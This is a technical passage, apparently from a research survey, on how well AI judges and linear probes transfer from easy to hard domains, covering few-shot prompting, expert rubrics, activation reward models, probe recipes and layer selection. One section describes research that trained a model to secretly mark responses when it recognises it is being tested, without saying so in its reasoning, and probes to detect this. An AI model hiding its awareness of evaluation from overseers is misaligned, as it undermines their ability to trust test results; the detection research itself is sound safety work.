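A few examples seem to be enough. For Qwen3-4B, average accuracy over the four categories was 82% with three examples, 83% with five and 84% with seven. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), which has models imitate the judgments of individual people, found that one example was significantly worse than four or eight, with no significant difference between four and eight. The content of the examples had a more robust effect than their number.

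The similarity of few-shot examples to the target also matters. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026), a study of judging whether documents are relevant to a search, notes that the choice and order of examples can be crucial. It cites a comparison of seven selection strategies, which concluded that examples should come from the same query as the item being judged. This advice is awkward for transfer because developers can follow it only if they already have trusted labels for the target.

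When a few-shot prompt asks a model to compare two answers, each example should show both answers and the correct verdict. *Codifying the Judge* (2026) uses such a template when it has a language model write programs that judge answers. The correct verdict should be "A" about as often as "B", or the model may learn from the examples to prefer one position.

Examples that give only a verdict can lower accuracy if they discourage reasoning. *MedUPS* (2026) tested models on answering questions about uncommon medical cases, rather than on judging answers. Five examples with answers but no reasoning lowered the accuracy of every open model and both frontier variants. The drop was largest for the models that normally reasoned most, so the examples probably led them to cut their reasoning short. *MedUPS* didn't test examples that included reasoning.

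Recent model judges gain little from examples, on average, on tasks where human judgment is the only standard. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. A model passed on a dataset if replacing one of the three human labels per item with the model's label lowered agreement within the panel by no more than a small margin. Models passed in 37.3% of 201 model–dataset pairs with a zero-shot prompt, 35.3% with examples, 35.3% when asked for reasoning, and 41.3% with a majority vote over the three prompts.

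Some individual models changed in ways the averages don't show. With examples, Gemini 3.1 Pro went from passing on 13 of the 20 datasets to 16, while GPT-5.6 Luna fell from 7 of 17 to 5. With the best prompting technique for each model and dataset, the pass rate rises to 47.3%. But picking the best technique requires human labels from the target, just as picking the best layer for a probe does.

### Written criteria and reasoning

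Criteria can help much more when people write them for each question. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,147 difficult pairs of answers, and in many of them the worse answer is longer, better formatted or more confident. Experts wrote two to ten yes-or-no criteria for each instruction without seeing the answers. Gemini 3 Pro chose the better answer in 57% of the pairs without criteria, 60% with criteria it wrote itself and 83% with the experts' criteria. The other six models scored about 25 to 28 points higher with the experts' criteria than with their own.

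In one case, a user asked for code to convert every possible SQL database query into another query language. The experts' criteria required the answer to state that this can't be done for all cases. The model's criteria specified particular software libraries, so it preferred an answer that falsely claimed full coverage. Using more compute to sample more sets of criteria gave flat or slightly worse results. Gemini 3 Flash reached 75% with two randomly chosen expert criteria per question, compared with 58% using its own full set.

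Judges made mistakes even with the right criteria. One correctly noted that an answer lacked the complete code the criteria required, but chose it anyway because its explanation was better.

Expert criteria add new supervision on the target. Listing what a sound proof must establish may be easier than checking a long one, but someone has to write the list for every problem, and the cooking labels contribute nothing. Choosing general criteria that fit existing preference data takes less work. *PReMISE* (2026) did this and raised a judge's accuracy from 65.0% to 68.6%. Polishing the wording of criteria without any human labels is less promising. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that this made judges agree more with one another but not with people, so agreement among judges is weak evidence that they are right.

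The benefit of reasoning also depends on the judge and the task. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) compared Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters with and without reasoning, and found that the larger ones had less room to improve because their verdicts without reasoning were already better. *Multi-Crit* (2025), which tests judges of text and images, also found larger gains for small models, and larger gains on problems with checkable answers than on open-ended ones. It warns that extra thinking may amplify biases in large models. The proofs are closer to the checkable problems, where gains were larger, because their errors can be identified.

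### Turning examples into activations

Examples in a prompt take up space and compute each time the judge runs. Chai, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment*, turn the examples into a fixed change to the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) without changing its weights.

The developer first writes each labelled example as a question about whether a response meets a criterion, runs it through the model, and records the output of every attention head at the last token. The developer then averages these outputs over the examples and stores one vector per head. Next, a 600-step search finds a subset of heads whose stored vectors improve the model's judgments on labelled examples. To score a new answer, the developer asks the same question without any examples in the prompt, replaces the chosen heads' outputs with the stored averages,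 and reads the probability of "Yes".

The 2025 preprint tested this on two vision-language models with about 7 billion parameters each, using up to 130 labelled examples from each category of RewardBench. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, overall accuracy was 72.0% for zero-shot verdicts, 74.6% with eight examples in the prompt and 77.2% for the activation method. On LLaVA-OneVision-7B, the figures were 57.9%, 50.7% and 68.8%, so adding the eight examples lowered accuracy. Using the probability of "Yes" as a score without changing the activations gave accuracy of about chance on both models, at 50.1% and 49.1%.

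With only 12 examples, the method scored 76.1% on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. With 130 it scored 77.2%, though the score didn't rise steadily in between. A model tuned with LoRA on 130 examples scored 73.6%. This may understate what LoRA can achieve, because the tuning made only three passes over the examples, or 390 presentations, compared with 3,200 in GENIES.

The preprint suggests that the method works best on narrow, well-defined tasks such as safety, where a few examples make the rule clear. One result that fits this is LLaVA-OneVision-7B's rise from 5% to 82% on safety questions with images. But on the text benchmark, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained only 2 points on safety and 8 on reasoning, a broad category where, according to the preprint, examples should be less informative.

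The largest gains are on PreferenceHack, a benchmark that Chai and colleagues built to test resistance to spurious cues. Its length set pairs a concise human-written summary with a deliberately tedious one by GPT-4o-mini. Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose the concise summary in 1.4% of pairs zero-shot, in 8.7% with eight examples in the prompt, and in 78.4% with the activation method and 80 examples. GPT-4o chose it in 3.9% of pairs zero-shot.

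These results show that a few examples can overturn a strong bias, but they aren't evidence of transfer. The 80 examples come from the same set as the test pairs, and in that set the better summary is always the shorter one. A judge that had learned only to prefer short answers would score 100%, but would fail on proofs where the complete argument is the longer one. The RewardBench results have a similar limitation, since the examples come from the same categories as the test questions. Chai and colleagues (2026) report that the method also withstands noisy examples and spurious reward signals. A test for the developer's purpose would score mathematics with the vectors stored from cooking pairs.

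The method requires access to the model's internals, so it can't be used with closed models. A developer with that access can also skip the question and the "Yes" and classify answers from the attention heads' outputs. One such baseline in the preprint, sparse attention vectors, reached 74.5% on RewardBench with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, about the same as prompting with eight examples.

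## Mass-mean and logistic-regression probes

Once a developer has saved the hidden states of the cooking answers, they can fit a linear probe using only those vectors, by either the mass-mean method or logistic regression. The two methods can give quite different directions for the same hidden states, and which one works better on the proofs depends on how the proofs differ from the cooking answers.

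### The two recipes

For a mass-mean probe, the developer averages the hidden states of the good answers to get μ⁺, averages those of the bad answers to get μ⁻, and subtracts:

w = μ⁺ − μ⁻.

The score is w·h, as before. Once the developer has picked a layer and a token to read, there is nothing left to tune.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, describe an optional correction:

w = Σ⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻).

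Σ is the covariance matrix, which measures how much each pair of features varies together. To compute it, the developer first subtracts μ⁺ from every good hidden state and μ⁻ from every bad one, which leaves only the variation among answers with the same label. Multiplying by the inverse of Σ lowers the weight on noisy features and lets one feature cancel noise in another. This gives the same result as linear discriminant analysis, a method from 1936. Marks and Tegmark use the correction only when the test data are of the same kind as the training data, so they drop it when they move a probe to a new dataset.

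Logistic regression treats σ(w·h + b) as the probability that an answer is good, and looks for the w and b that minimise the average log loss:

loss = −[y ln σ(w·h + b) + (1 − y) ln(1 − σ(w·h + b))],

where y is 1 for a good answer and 0 for a bad one. No formula gives the solution, so an optimiser adjusts w step by step. Each answer pulls on w in proportion to the error y − σ(w·h + b), so the answers that the probe gets wrong or finds difficult determine most of the direction. In a mass-mean probe, every good answer counts equally, and so does every bad one.

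When the data come in pairs, the developer can instead fit logistic regression to the differences h_good − h_bad without the constant b.

The two recipes meet in one important case. Suppose the good and bad hidden states both follow Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions, with different means but the same covariance Σ. The quadratic terms in the two densities then cancel, which leaves

ln [p(h | good) / p(h | bad)] = (μ⁺ − μ⁻)ᵀΣ⁻¹h + constant.

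The true probability that an answer is good is therefore the sigmoid of a linear function of h, which is the form that logistic regression fits. With unlimited data, the true probabilities minimise the log loss, so logistic regression finds the corrected mass-mean direction, w = Σ⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻), up to scale. Real hidden states aren't Gaussian and the data are limited, but this case is a good guide to how the two probes differ.

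### A shift that favours mass-mean

Suppose each hidden state has only two numbers. The first rises with both the soundness of the answer and the formality of the writing. The second rises only with formality. In the cooking data, good and bad answers are equally formal on average, so the mean difference is δ = (2, 0). Formality moves both numbers together, giving them a correlation of 0.9 and the covariance matrix [[2, 1.8], [1.8, 2]].

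The mass-mean direction is (2, 0), so this probe uses only the first number. The corrected direction is Σ⁻¹(2, 0) = (5.26, −4.74), which is proportional to (1, −0.9). The corrected probe therefore subtracts 0.9 times the second number from the first, which removes the estimated contribution of formality.

If the dividing line lies halfway between the two means, a probe labels this share of answers correctly:

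accuracy = Φ(w·δ / (2√(wᵀΣw))),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. For mass-mean with w = (1, 0), the fraction is 2 / (2 × 1.41) = 0.71, and the accuracy is 76%. The correction reduces the spread of the scores from 1.41 to 0.62 without changing the distance between the means, which raises the fraction to 1.62 and the accuracy to 95%.

Suppose that in the proofs, formal writing raises the second number but lowers the first. The means stay the same and the correlation becomes −0.9. Subtracting the second number now adds noise, so the spread grows to 2.62 and the corrected probe's accuracy falls to 65%. Mass-mean stays at 76% because it does not use the correlation.

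The correction can help even if the correlation is weaker in the target than in the source. If c is the covariance of the two numbers in the target, the corrected score has variance 3.62 − 1.8c, while the mass-mean score has variance 2. The corrected probe is therefore better whenever c is above 0.9, half the covariance in the source. At c = 0, the corrected probe scores 70%.

These accuracies are for labelling single answers. When a probe chooses the better of two independent answers, the 2 in front of the square root becomes √2 and all the accuracies rise. Mass-mean then scores 84% on both source and target, while the corrected probe falls from 99% on the source to 71% on the target.

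### Length cues

Suppose instead that the second number measures length, and that good cooking answers tend to be longer. The mean difference is (2, 2). Each number has variance 1 and the two are uncorrelated, so the covariance is the identity matrix. Multiplying the mean difference by the inverse covariance changes nothing, so both probes use the direction (2, 2) and label 92% of cooking answers correctly.

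In the proofs, the flawed answers are longer, and the mean difference is (2, −2). Then w·δ = 4 − 4 = 0, and both probes score 50%. If correct and flawed answers had the same average length, both probes would score 76%, compared with 84% for a probe that used only the first number. With a stronger reversal, (2, −3), they would score 36%. The correction can't help here because it acts on variation within each class, and the length cue is a difference between the classes.

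Length often varies a lot among answers of the same quality. If that variance is 9 instead of 1 in this example, logistic regression has the advantage. The mass-mean direction is still (2, 2), but the corrected direction is (2, 0.22), which gives length little weight.

| Change from source to target | Mass-mean: source → target | Corrected: source → target |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between features flips | 76% → 76% | 95% → 65% |
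| Length cue reverses, length varies little | 92% → 50% | 92% → 50% |
| Length cue reverses, length varies widely | 74% → 50% | 85% → 80% |

Mass-mean probes are unaffected by changes in how features vary together, but they give full weight to any feature whose average differs between good and bad answers, however noisy that feature is. They therefore aren't generally more robust than logistic-regression probes.

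A better way to deal with a length cue is to add source pairs in which the better answer is shorter. If these make up half the pairs, the mean difference becomes (2, 0) and both probes ignore length. A few such pairs do little for mass-mean. When they make up a tenth, the mean difference is (2, 1.6), and the accuracy on the proofs rises only from 50% to 56%. (This is for the case with identity covariance.)

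The developer can also remove the cue's direction from the probe. *HARVE* (2026), a method for repairing reward models, estimates such directions as mean differences. It collects pairs in which a reward model wrongly scores an answer that exploits one of its weaknesses above a good answer, averages the shift in the last hidden state from the good answer to the exploiting one, and edits the reward head to be less sensitive to that shift. In the two-number example, removing the length direction (0, 1) from (2, 2) leaves (2, 0), which scores 84% on the proofs. But the developer has to know which cue to look for and have labelled examples of it.

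### Sample size and regularisation

The worked examples assume the developer knows the means and covariances exactly. A GENIES training set of 650 pairs gives 1,300 hidden states, each with 2,048 numbers on Llama-3.2-1B.

The 1,300 hidden states are too few to make the covariance matrix Σ invertible. Σ has about 2.1 million distinct entries, and the hidden states do not vary at all in hundreds of directions. The usual remedy is to add a constant λ to each diagonal entry.

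Logistic regression has a related problem when there are more features than examples, because a linear probe can then almost always separate the training answers perfectly, even if the labels are random. Once the weights w separate the answers, doubling w always lowers the loss, so the loss has no minimum. As training continues, the direction of w approaches the one that leaves the widest gap between the two classes, and that direction depends only on the few answers nearest the gap. To prevent this, developers add L2 regularisation, a penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖² on large weights.

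A very strong penalty turns logistic regression into a mass-mean probe. When w is close to zero, the predicted probability is about 0.5 for every answer. With equal numbers of good and bad answers, the slope of the average loss then points along the mean difference, and the solution is

w ≈ (μ⁺ − μ⁻) / (4λ).

Adding a very large λ to the diagonal of Σ has the same effect on the corrected direction. The two probes are therefore the extremes of a range set by λ. Without target labels, a developer would normally choose λ by accuracy on held-out source answers. In the first worked example, the corrected direction transfers worse but scores 95% on the source, so this method would favour a weak penalty.

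A mass-mean probe has no λ, but it too needs enough data. Suppose the 2,048 features are independent with variance 1, and the true mean difference has length 2. A probe with the exact direction would label 84% of answers correctly. Error in the estimated means adds a random component to w, so a mass-mean probe would reach about 62% with 100 answers of each kind, 73% with 650 and 83% with 10,000. These estimates are probably pessimistic for a real model, where most of the variation lies in far fewer than 2,048 directions.

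*Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) reports signs of the same problem even with 32,000 training pairs. The model runs its stack of layers four times per token. A logistic-regression probe on the 2,048 numbers from the last pass chose the preferred reply in 61.5% of held-out pairs. Accuracy was 60.6% with all four passes (8,192 numbers) and 62.5% with the last pass compressed to the 512 directions with the most variation. These differences are small, but adding features did not improve accuracy.

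### Comparisons on true and false statements

Most direct comparisons of the two probes test whether they can tell true statements from false ones. Marks and Tegmark used datasets of simple statements, for example about which country a city is in or which of two numbers is larger. They fitted probes on one or two datasets and tested them on the others, using LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

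Mass-mean probes were less accurate than logistic-regression probes on the smallest model and about equally accurate on the two larger ones. When fitted on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another, both kinds of probe were more than 95% accurate at judging Spanish–English translations. Adding opposites to the training data, such as negated statements about cities, improved transfer.

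Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the directions affect the model's output. They gave the model two labelled statements and an unlabelled third, and measured how strongly it favoured "TRUE" over "FALSE" for the third. They added the probe's direction to the hidden states of false statements, or subtracted it from those of true ones. In the table, 0 means that this had no effect, and 1 means that the model favoured the wrong label as strongly as it does for unaltered statements where that label is correct.

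| Training data | Probe | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Mass-mean | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations | Mass-mean | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Larger and smaller numbers | Logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
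| Larger and smaller numbers | Mass-mean | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |

When a fourth training set is included, mass-mean probes had a larger effect than logistic-regression probes in 14 of 16 comparisons. The gap was wide on the 13-billion-parameter model and mostly small on the largest model.

Some of the gap may come from differences in step size. Marks and Tegmark scaled each direction so that adding it moved the average false statement's probe score to that of the average true statement. For mass-mean, this step is the full mean difference, μ⁺ − μ⁻, but for logistic regression it is shorter whenever the direction tilts away from that difference. In the first worked example, the mass-mean step would move the soundness number by 2 and the corrected step by only 1.1.

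A strong effect on the model's output also doesn't guarantee good transfer. Marks and Tegmark fitted a mass-mean probe to text unrelated to truth that ended in either a likely or an unlikely word. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the probe's direction had effects of 0.70 and 0.54, larger than those of any logistic-regression probe fitted to true and false statements. But probes fitted to that text scored worse than chance on some truth datasets. The accuracy results are therefore a better guide for a developer who needs a reward model, and they show mass-mean and logistic-regression probes roughly tied.

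Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, also found that the choice of probe matters little once the model is good enough. They compared logistic regression, mass-mean, a support vector machine (which looks for the widest gap between classes) and a small neural network. They fitted each probe on plain statements about six topics and tested it on negated statements about the same topics. They counted an AUROC above 0.5 as success, which only requires doing better than chance. All four probes failed on every topic with Llama-2-7B and succeeded on every topic with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. From Llama-2-13B-Chat upwards, the differences between the probes were negligible.

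Bao and colleagues also checked that the pattern came from the trained model and not from the probes themselves. On a Llama-3.1-8B with random weights, the probes' AUROCs were between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 on the trained model.

Neither of these studies tests transfer from easy to hard questions, which is the cooking developer's problem. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested it in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained Bob. They fitted probes on Alice's easy questions, using up to 4,000 examples and a fixed L2 penalty, and tested them on Bob's hard ones.

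Each probing method is scored by the share of an AUROC gap that it recovers. The bottom of the gap is the AUROC of a probe fitted to Bob's wrong labels, and the top is the AUROC of a probe fitted to correct labels in Alice's prompts. On average, mass-mean recovered 69% of the gap, logistic regression 68% and linear discriminant analysis 60%.

Logistic regression and mass-mean probes scored almost the same overall, but logistic regression did better on all four datasets about language and facts, including sentiment and science questions, while mass-mean did better on all five arithmetic datasets. These counts leave out two datasets on which the gap was too small to measure reliably. Linear discriminant analysis is the same as the corrected mass-mean probe, so its low score fits the first worked example. The score may also be low because 4,000 examples are too few to estimate the covariance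 of the larger models' hidden states.

Mallen and colleagues did better by showing the model each question twice, once followed by the answer "true" and once by "false", and giving the probe both hidden states. Logistic-regression probes then recovered 75% of the gap, and mass-mean probes recovered 72%.

In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) fitted both kinds of probe but didn't discuss how they compare. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to add a special symbol to its response when it recognises that it is being tested, without mentioning this in its reasoning. They fitted probes on the original model, using sentences in which it mentioned being tested, and checked whether those probes could predict the symbol. For each of three labels, they fitted a mass-mean probe and a softmax classifier, which is equivalent to logistic regression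 when there are two classes.

The table gives the median AUROC over four benchmarks, read just before the model starts to reason.

| Label | Mass-mean | Softmax |
|---|---|---|
| The question looks like a test | 0.642 | 0.477 |
| The user intends to evaluate the model | 0.519 | 0.542 |
| Either | 0.661 | 0.635 |

Mass-mean's clear lead in the first row is not good evidence that it is the better probe. Donnelly and colleagues report the same scores at eleven positions in the text, and mass-mean is ahead in only 18 of the 33 comparisons. All six scores in the table are also below 0.692, the 95th percentile for unrelated directions that went through the same selection. Since both probes score about as well as unrelated directions, their order means little.

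### The four GENIES variants

GENIES applies mean differences to pairs of better and worse answers. Clymer and colleagues tested three such methods, which compare directions by cosine similarity and so ignore vector length. They also tested a related method that fits a probe without labels.

Mass Mean Shift is the mass-mean probe of the earlier sections. For each of 48 attention heads, it takes the average output at the last token over the better answers and subtracts the average over the worse ones, which gives a direction wₖ. (The written recipe reverses the subtraction, but the stated aim is instruction-following minus its absence, so better minus worse must be what it means.) If aₖ(y) is the output of head k for answer y, the comparison of two target answers is

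s(y₁, y₂) = (1/48) × Σₖ cos(wₖ, aₖ(y₁) − aₖ(y₂)),

where Σₖ is a sum over the heads. The method prefers y₁ if s is positive. It makes no covariance correction, though it does use logistic regression to choose the heads. To turn s into a probability, Clymer and colleagues fit a logistic curve on source data.

The cosines prevent a head with large outputs from dominating the others. But s compares two answers without scoring each one, so A can beat B, B can beat C, and C can beat A. A developer who wants to rank many answers, or to use the signal in reinforcement learning, could replace the cosines with dot products, which give each answer a fixed score.

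Linear artificial tomography (LAT) also subtracts the mean for worse answers from the mean for better ones, but it uses whole hidden states from 16 layers instead of attention heads. Clymer and colleagues tried it with two prompts. The first contains only the instruction and the answer, as in Mass Mean Shift. The second tells the model to consider how far the responder follows the instruction, and ends with an unfinished sentence about the probability that the responder did so. With this prompt, LAT uses the hidden states at the last token of the phrase "followed the instruction".

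Contrastive representation arithmetic (CRA) tries to isolate truth. After each answer, the prompt asks whether the responder successfully followed the instruction, and the developer runs it once with "Yes" and once with "No". Write P for the preferred answer and D for the other one. For each training pair, the method computes

[φ(P, Yes) − φ(P, No)] − [φ(D, Yes) − φ(D, No)],

where φ is the output of an attention head, and then averages over the pairs. For the preferred answer, "Yes" is true, so the first bracket contains the difference between true and false plus the difference between the words "Yes" and "No". For the other answer, "Yes" is false, so the second bracket contains the difference between false and true plus the same difference between the words. Subtracting cancels the words and doubles the difference between true and false.

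CRA should also remove part of a length cue. If length adds the same amount to the head's output whichever word follows, that amount cancels inside each bracket. But if the model is more likely to accept "Yes" after a long answer, the effect of length remains after both subtractions.

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) uses the same questions without any labels. It subtracts the average "Yes" state from every "Yes" state and the average "No" state from every "No" state, so that the words themselves don't separate the two groups. It then searches for a direction that minimises

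[p(Yes) − (1 − p(No))]² + min(p(Yes), p(No))².

Here p is the probability that the probe assigns to each completed statement being true. The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to 1, and the second stops the probe from giving 0.5 to every statement. Because CCS trains without labels, it doesn't determine which end of the direction represents truth. Mallen and colleagues therefore reversed a CCS probe if it scored below chance on labelled source data.

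| Method | Reads | What it subtracts | Uses labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass Mean Shift | 48 attention heads | Mean for worse answers from mean for better ones | Yes |
| LAT | Hidden states in 16 layers | Mean for worse answers from mean for better ones | Yes |
| CRA | 48 attention heads | "No" from "Yes", then worse from better | Yes |
| CCS | States after "Yes" and "No" | The average "Yes" and "No" states | No |

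### Preference data

GENIES doesn't show which of the two probes is better for reward modelling, because Clymer and colleagues used logistic regression only to select attention heads. Other researchers have fitted linear probes to human preferences, but no one seems to have compared mass-mean and logistic-regression probes on the same preference pairs.

The existing logistic-regression results are modest. Kirin's probe reached 61.5% accuracy on HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations in which a person chose the better of two final replies. Always choosing the longer reply gives 51.8%, so the probe uses more than length. A small neural network that scores each reply separately reached 64.9%, 2.3 points above a linear probe on the same compressed input. Some of the preference signal in these hidden states therefore doesn't lie along a single direction, and neither a logistic-regression probe nor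 a mass-mean probe could recover that part.

Kirin also compared two ways of fitting logistic regression. Fitting it to the differences between paired replies gave the 61.5%. Fitting it to single replies labelled as chosen or rejected, and then comparing their scores, gave 60.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. A mass-mean probe would give the same direction either way, because the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages. For logistic regression, the choice could matter more on other data, because much of the variation within each class of single replies comes from the subject of the conversation, and most of that variation cancels when paired replies are subtracted.

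An earlier version of the same paper reported 84.5% for the linear probe, because it tested the probe on rows derived from its own training pairs. This mistake is easy to make when a developer stores each pair in both orders and then splits the rows at random, which often puts one copy in the training set and its mirror image in the test set. To prevent this, both copies of a pair have to go into the same set.

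The choice of source data may matter more than the choice of probe. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) describes linear reward heads trained with the Bradley–Terry loss on a frozen Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which makes them logistic-regression probes. Each head was trained on 10,000 pairs from one of four preference datasets, and all were tested on UltraFeedback, one of the four. The heads trained on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF did worse than the one trained on SHP, a dataset of Reddit comments, even though HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF gave reasonably large differences between the scores of good and bad answers. The paper's explanation is that the comparisons in these two datasets covered too little of what UltraFeedback compares.

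Probes can also predict a judge's verdict from its hidden states before the model writes it. *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes* (2025) reports that linear probes on a prompted judge's hidden states were more accurate than the judge's own output, and cheaper to run. The cooking developer could ask the model which answer is better and fit a probe to the hidden states that follow the question. Once those states are saved, fitting both a mass-mean and a logistic-regression probe takes little extra work.

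## Choosing the layer and token to read

Llama-3.2-1B produces 4,800 hidden states for a 300-token cooking answer, one for each token at each of its sixteen layers. A probe usually reads only one of them. The last token is a natural default because only its hidden states can depend on the whole answer. No layer is an equally natural default, and a poor choice can make a probe rank the target answers backwards.

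### What changes with depth

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, fitted a logistic-regression probe at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested each probe on other tasks. From layer 4 onwards, probes fitted on their simplest task, with statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", separated true from false almost perfectly. On negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, ranking nearly every false statement above nearly every true one. Probes from the middle layers classified both kinds of statement correctly.

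This problem doesn't show up in accuracy on the source. Poulis and colleagues explain it with two directions, one that tracks truth in any sentence and one that flips when the sentence contains "not". At layer 7, the flipping direction explains about 38% of the truth-related variance and the general one about 10%. At layer 12 they explain about a third each, and in deeper layers the general direction explains more. Marks and Tegmark had seen the same progression in LLaMA-2-13B. In early layers, the axes that separate true from false point in opposite directions for plain and negated statements, but deeper in the model they become perpendicular and then line up. One interpretation is that the early layers represent how closely a city and a country are associated, and a close association goes with truth in plain statements and with falsehood in negated ones.

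The layer at which a probe can read correctness also depends on the task. In the tests by Poulis and colleagues, probes could read the truth of simple factual statements from early to middle layers, but they needed much later layers for equations such as "37 + 15 = 52" and statements that require counting cities. This is a problem for the cooking developer because judging advice about rice is closer to recalling a fact, while judging a proof takes several steps. The best layer for cooking may come before the model has computed anything useful about the proof.

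Reading the last layer is risky because its hidden states are used to predict the next token. *Layer by layer, module by module* (2026) found that in vision transformers, which process images, performance degrades more in the final layers than in intermediate ones when the new data differ from the pretraining data. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, transfer between sycophantic lying and other kinds of falsehood peaked twice in most models, once in the middle layers and once near the end. A sweep that samples only a few layers could miss either peak.

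Some failures may have little to do with the layer. At layer 25, a probe that Poulis and colleagues fitted on statements about two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on statements that require counting among five cities. A probe fitted on the counting task reached 0.82 at the same layer, so the layer did contain the information, but along a different direction.

### Selecting a layer without target labels

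Researchers usually choose the layer whose probe does best on held-out source examples. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) fits a mass-mean probe at each of 32 layers, scores it by five-fold cross-validation on the training data, and takes the earliest layer with the highest AUROC. Both members of a pair stay in the same fold, which prevents the leak between training and test copies that inflated Kirin's first result. Mass-mean probes suit a sweep over layers because they need no optimisation.

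This avoids using target data to make the choice, but it can't detect the negation problem. If several layers tie on the source, taking the earliest could make things worse, since Poulis and colleagues found the reversed probes in the early layers. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) shows that good results on the source don't guarantee transfer. Its probe, fitted and tuned on TruthfulQA, beat the model's own judgments by nearly 20 percentage points on that dataset's test questions, but was close to chance on some other datasets.

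A better method uses several source domains and treats each in turn as a stand-in for the target:

1. Run the model once on all the source answers and save the hidden states at every layer.
2. For each layer ℓ and each source domain s, fit a probe on the other domains and measure its accuracy A(ℓ, s) on s.
3. Choose the layer with the highest average, (1/S) × Σₛ A(ℓ, s), where S is the number of domains.
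4. Refit the probe at that layer on all the source domains, and test it once on the target.

If the two domains were plain and negated city statements, layer 7 would score close to 0 in step 2 and a good middle layer would score close to 1. Both layers would look nearly perfect if they were validated only within the plain statements.

*Adaptive Transfer of Representational Signatures for LLM Reliability Detection* (2026) uses a similar procedure. For each source domain, it fits a mean-difference direction on 70% of the questions and measures AUROC on the other 30%, then picks the layer with the highest average across domains. Its sources are five question-answering datasets or six mathematics subjects, with one more held out as the target. This favours a layer at which every source domain is readable. But it fits and validates each direction within one domain, so a layer could score well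 even if the directions for different domains were opposite. Step 2 checks that a single direction works across domains.

The cooking developer has only one domain but can hold out part of it. Holding out the longest answers, or those that only experienced cooks can judge, would resemble the shift to proofs more closely than holding out a random fifth. Adding trusted pairs on other subjects would be even better. But a held-out domain exposes only the failures it shares with the target, so negated statements about cities wouldn't have revealed the counting problem.

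Saving the last token's activations at all sixteen layers of Llama-3.2-1B takes only about 85 megabytes for 650 pairs, at two bytes per number. Saving them for every token of 300-token answers would take about 26 gigabytes, so it makes sense to choose a few candidate positions in advance. When the averages from step 3 are noisy, a layer in the middle of a broad plateau is a safer choice than an isolated peak.

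### What a leaked choice is worth

Picking the layer by its accuracy on the target inflates the result in two ways, the first of which is luck. Suppose a probe's true accuracy on the target is 60% at all sixteen layers, and the developer tests each layer on the same 750 pairs. The standard error is 1.8 points. If the errors at different layers were independent, the best of the sixteen would on average score 1.77 standard errors too high, at about 63%. Testing every layer on the same pairs correlates the errors, which shrinks the effect. With a correlation of 0.7, the excess is 1.77 × √(1 − 0.7) × 1.8, or about 1.7 points. With the same correlation but only 125 pairs, it would be about 4 points.

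The other part comes from real information in the target labels. A developer can use them to find a layer that suits the target, which they could not have done without those labels. In the negation example, choosing the layer this way could replace a reversed probe with a nearly perfect one, and the advantage would remain however much test data was added.

*Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) compared choosing the layer on test data with choosing it on validation data in models of electrical brain recordings, across 36 combinations of benchmark, model and starting weights. Choosing on validation data lowered the best layer's score by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst case. In 9 of the 36 combinations, an intermediate layer appeared to beat the model's output only because it was chosen on test data. In 11, an intermediate layer's advantage remained when the layer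 was chosen on validation data. The largest of these advantages also appeared in a copy of the model with random weights, so it came from the architecture rather than from training. The figures may differ for language models, but anyone who reports that a middle layer is best should also choose the layer on validation data and test a copy of the model with random weights.

For language models, *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) shows how the choice of layer changes how much a shift appears to hurt a probe. Its probes are trained on medical facts in textbook wording and tested on the same kind of facts in other styles. The main results use the layer that did best on held-out facts for each model and style, which requires labels in every style. Choosing the layer from textbook validation data alone raised the average gap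 between styles to 0.160, larger than under either selection rule that used the other styles. Moving to a different collection of medical questions still hurt performance more than changing the style.

A leak can also affect some results in a study and not others. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* chose layer 33 of Llama-3.3-70B, the kind of probe and the way of combining tokens by how well probes transferred among five kinds of truth, so the excellent transfer it reports among those five is probably a little optimistic. The sycophantic lying dataset played no part in these choices, so the leak does not explain the probes' failure on it. But the probes may have failed partly because the chosen settings suit the other kinds of truth better.

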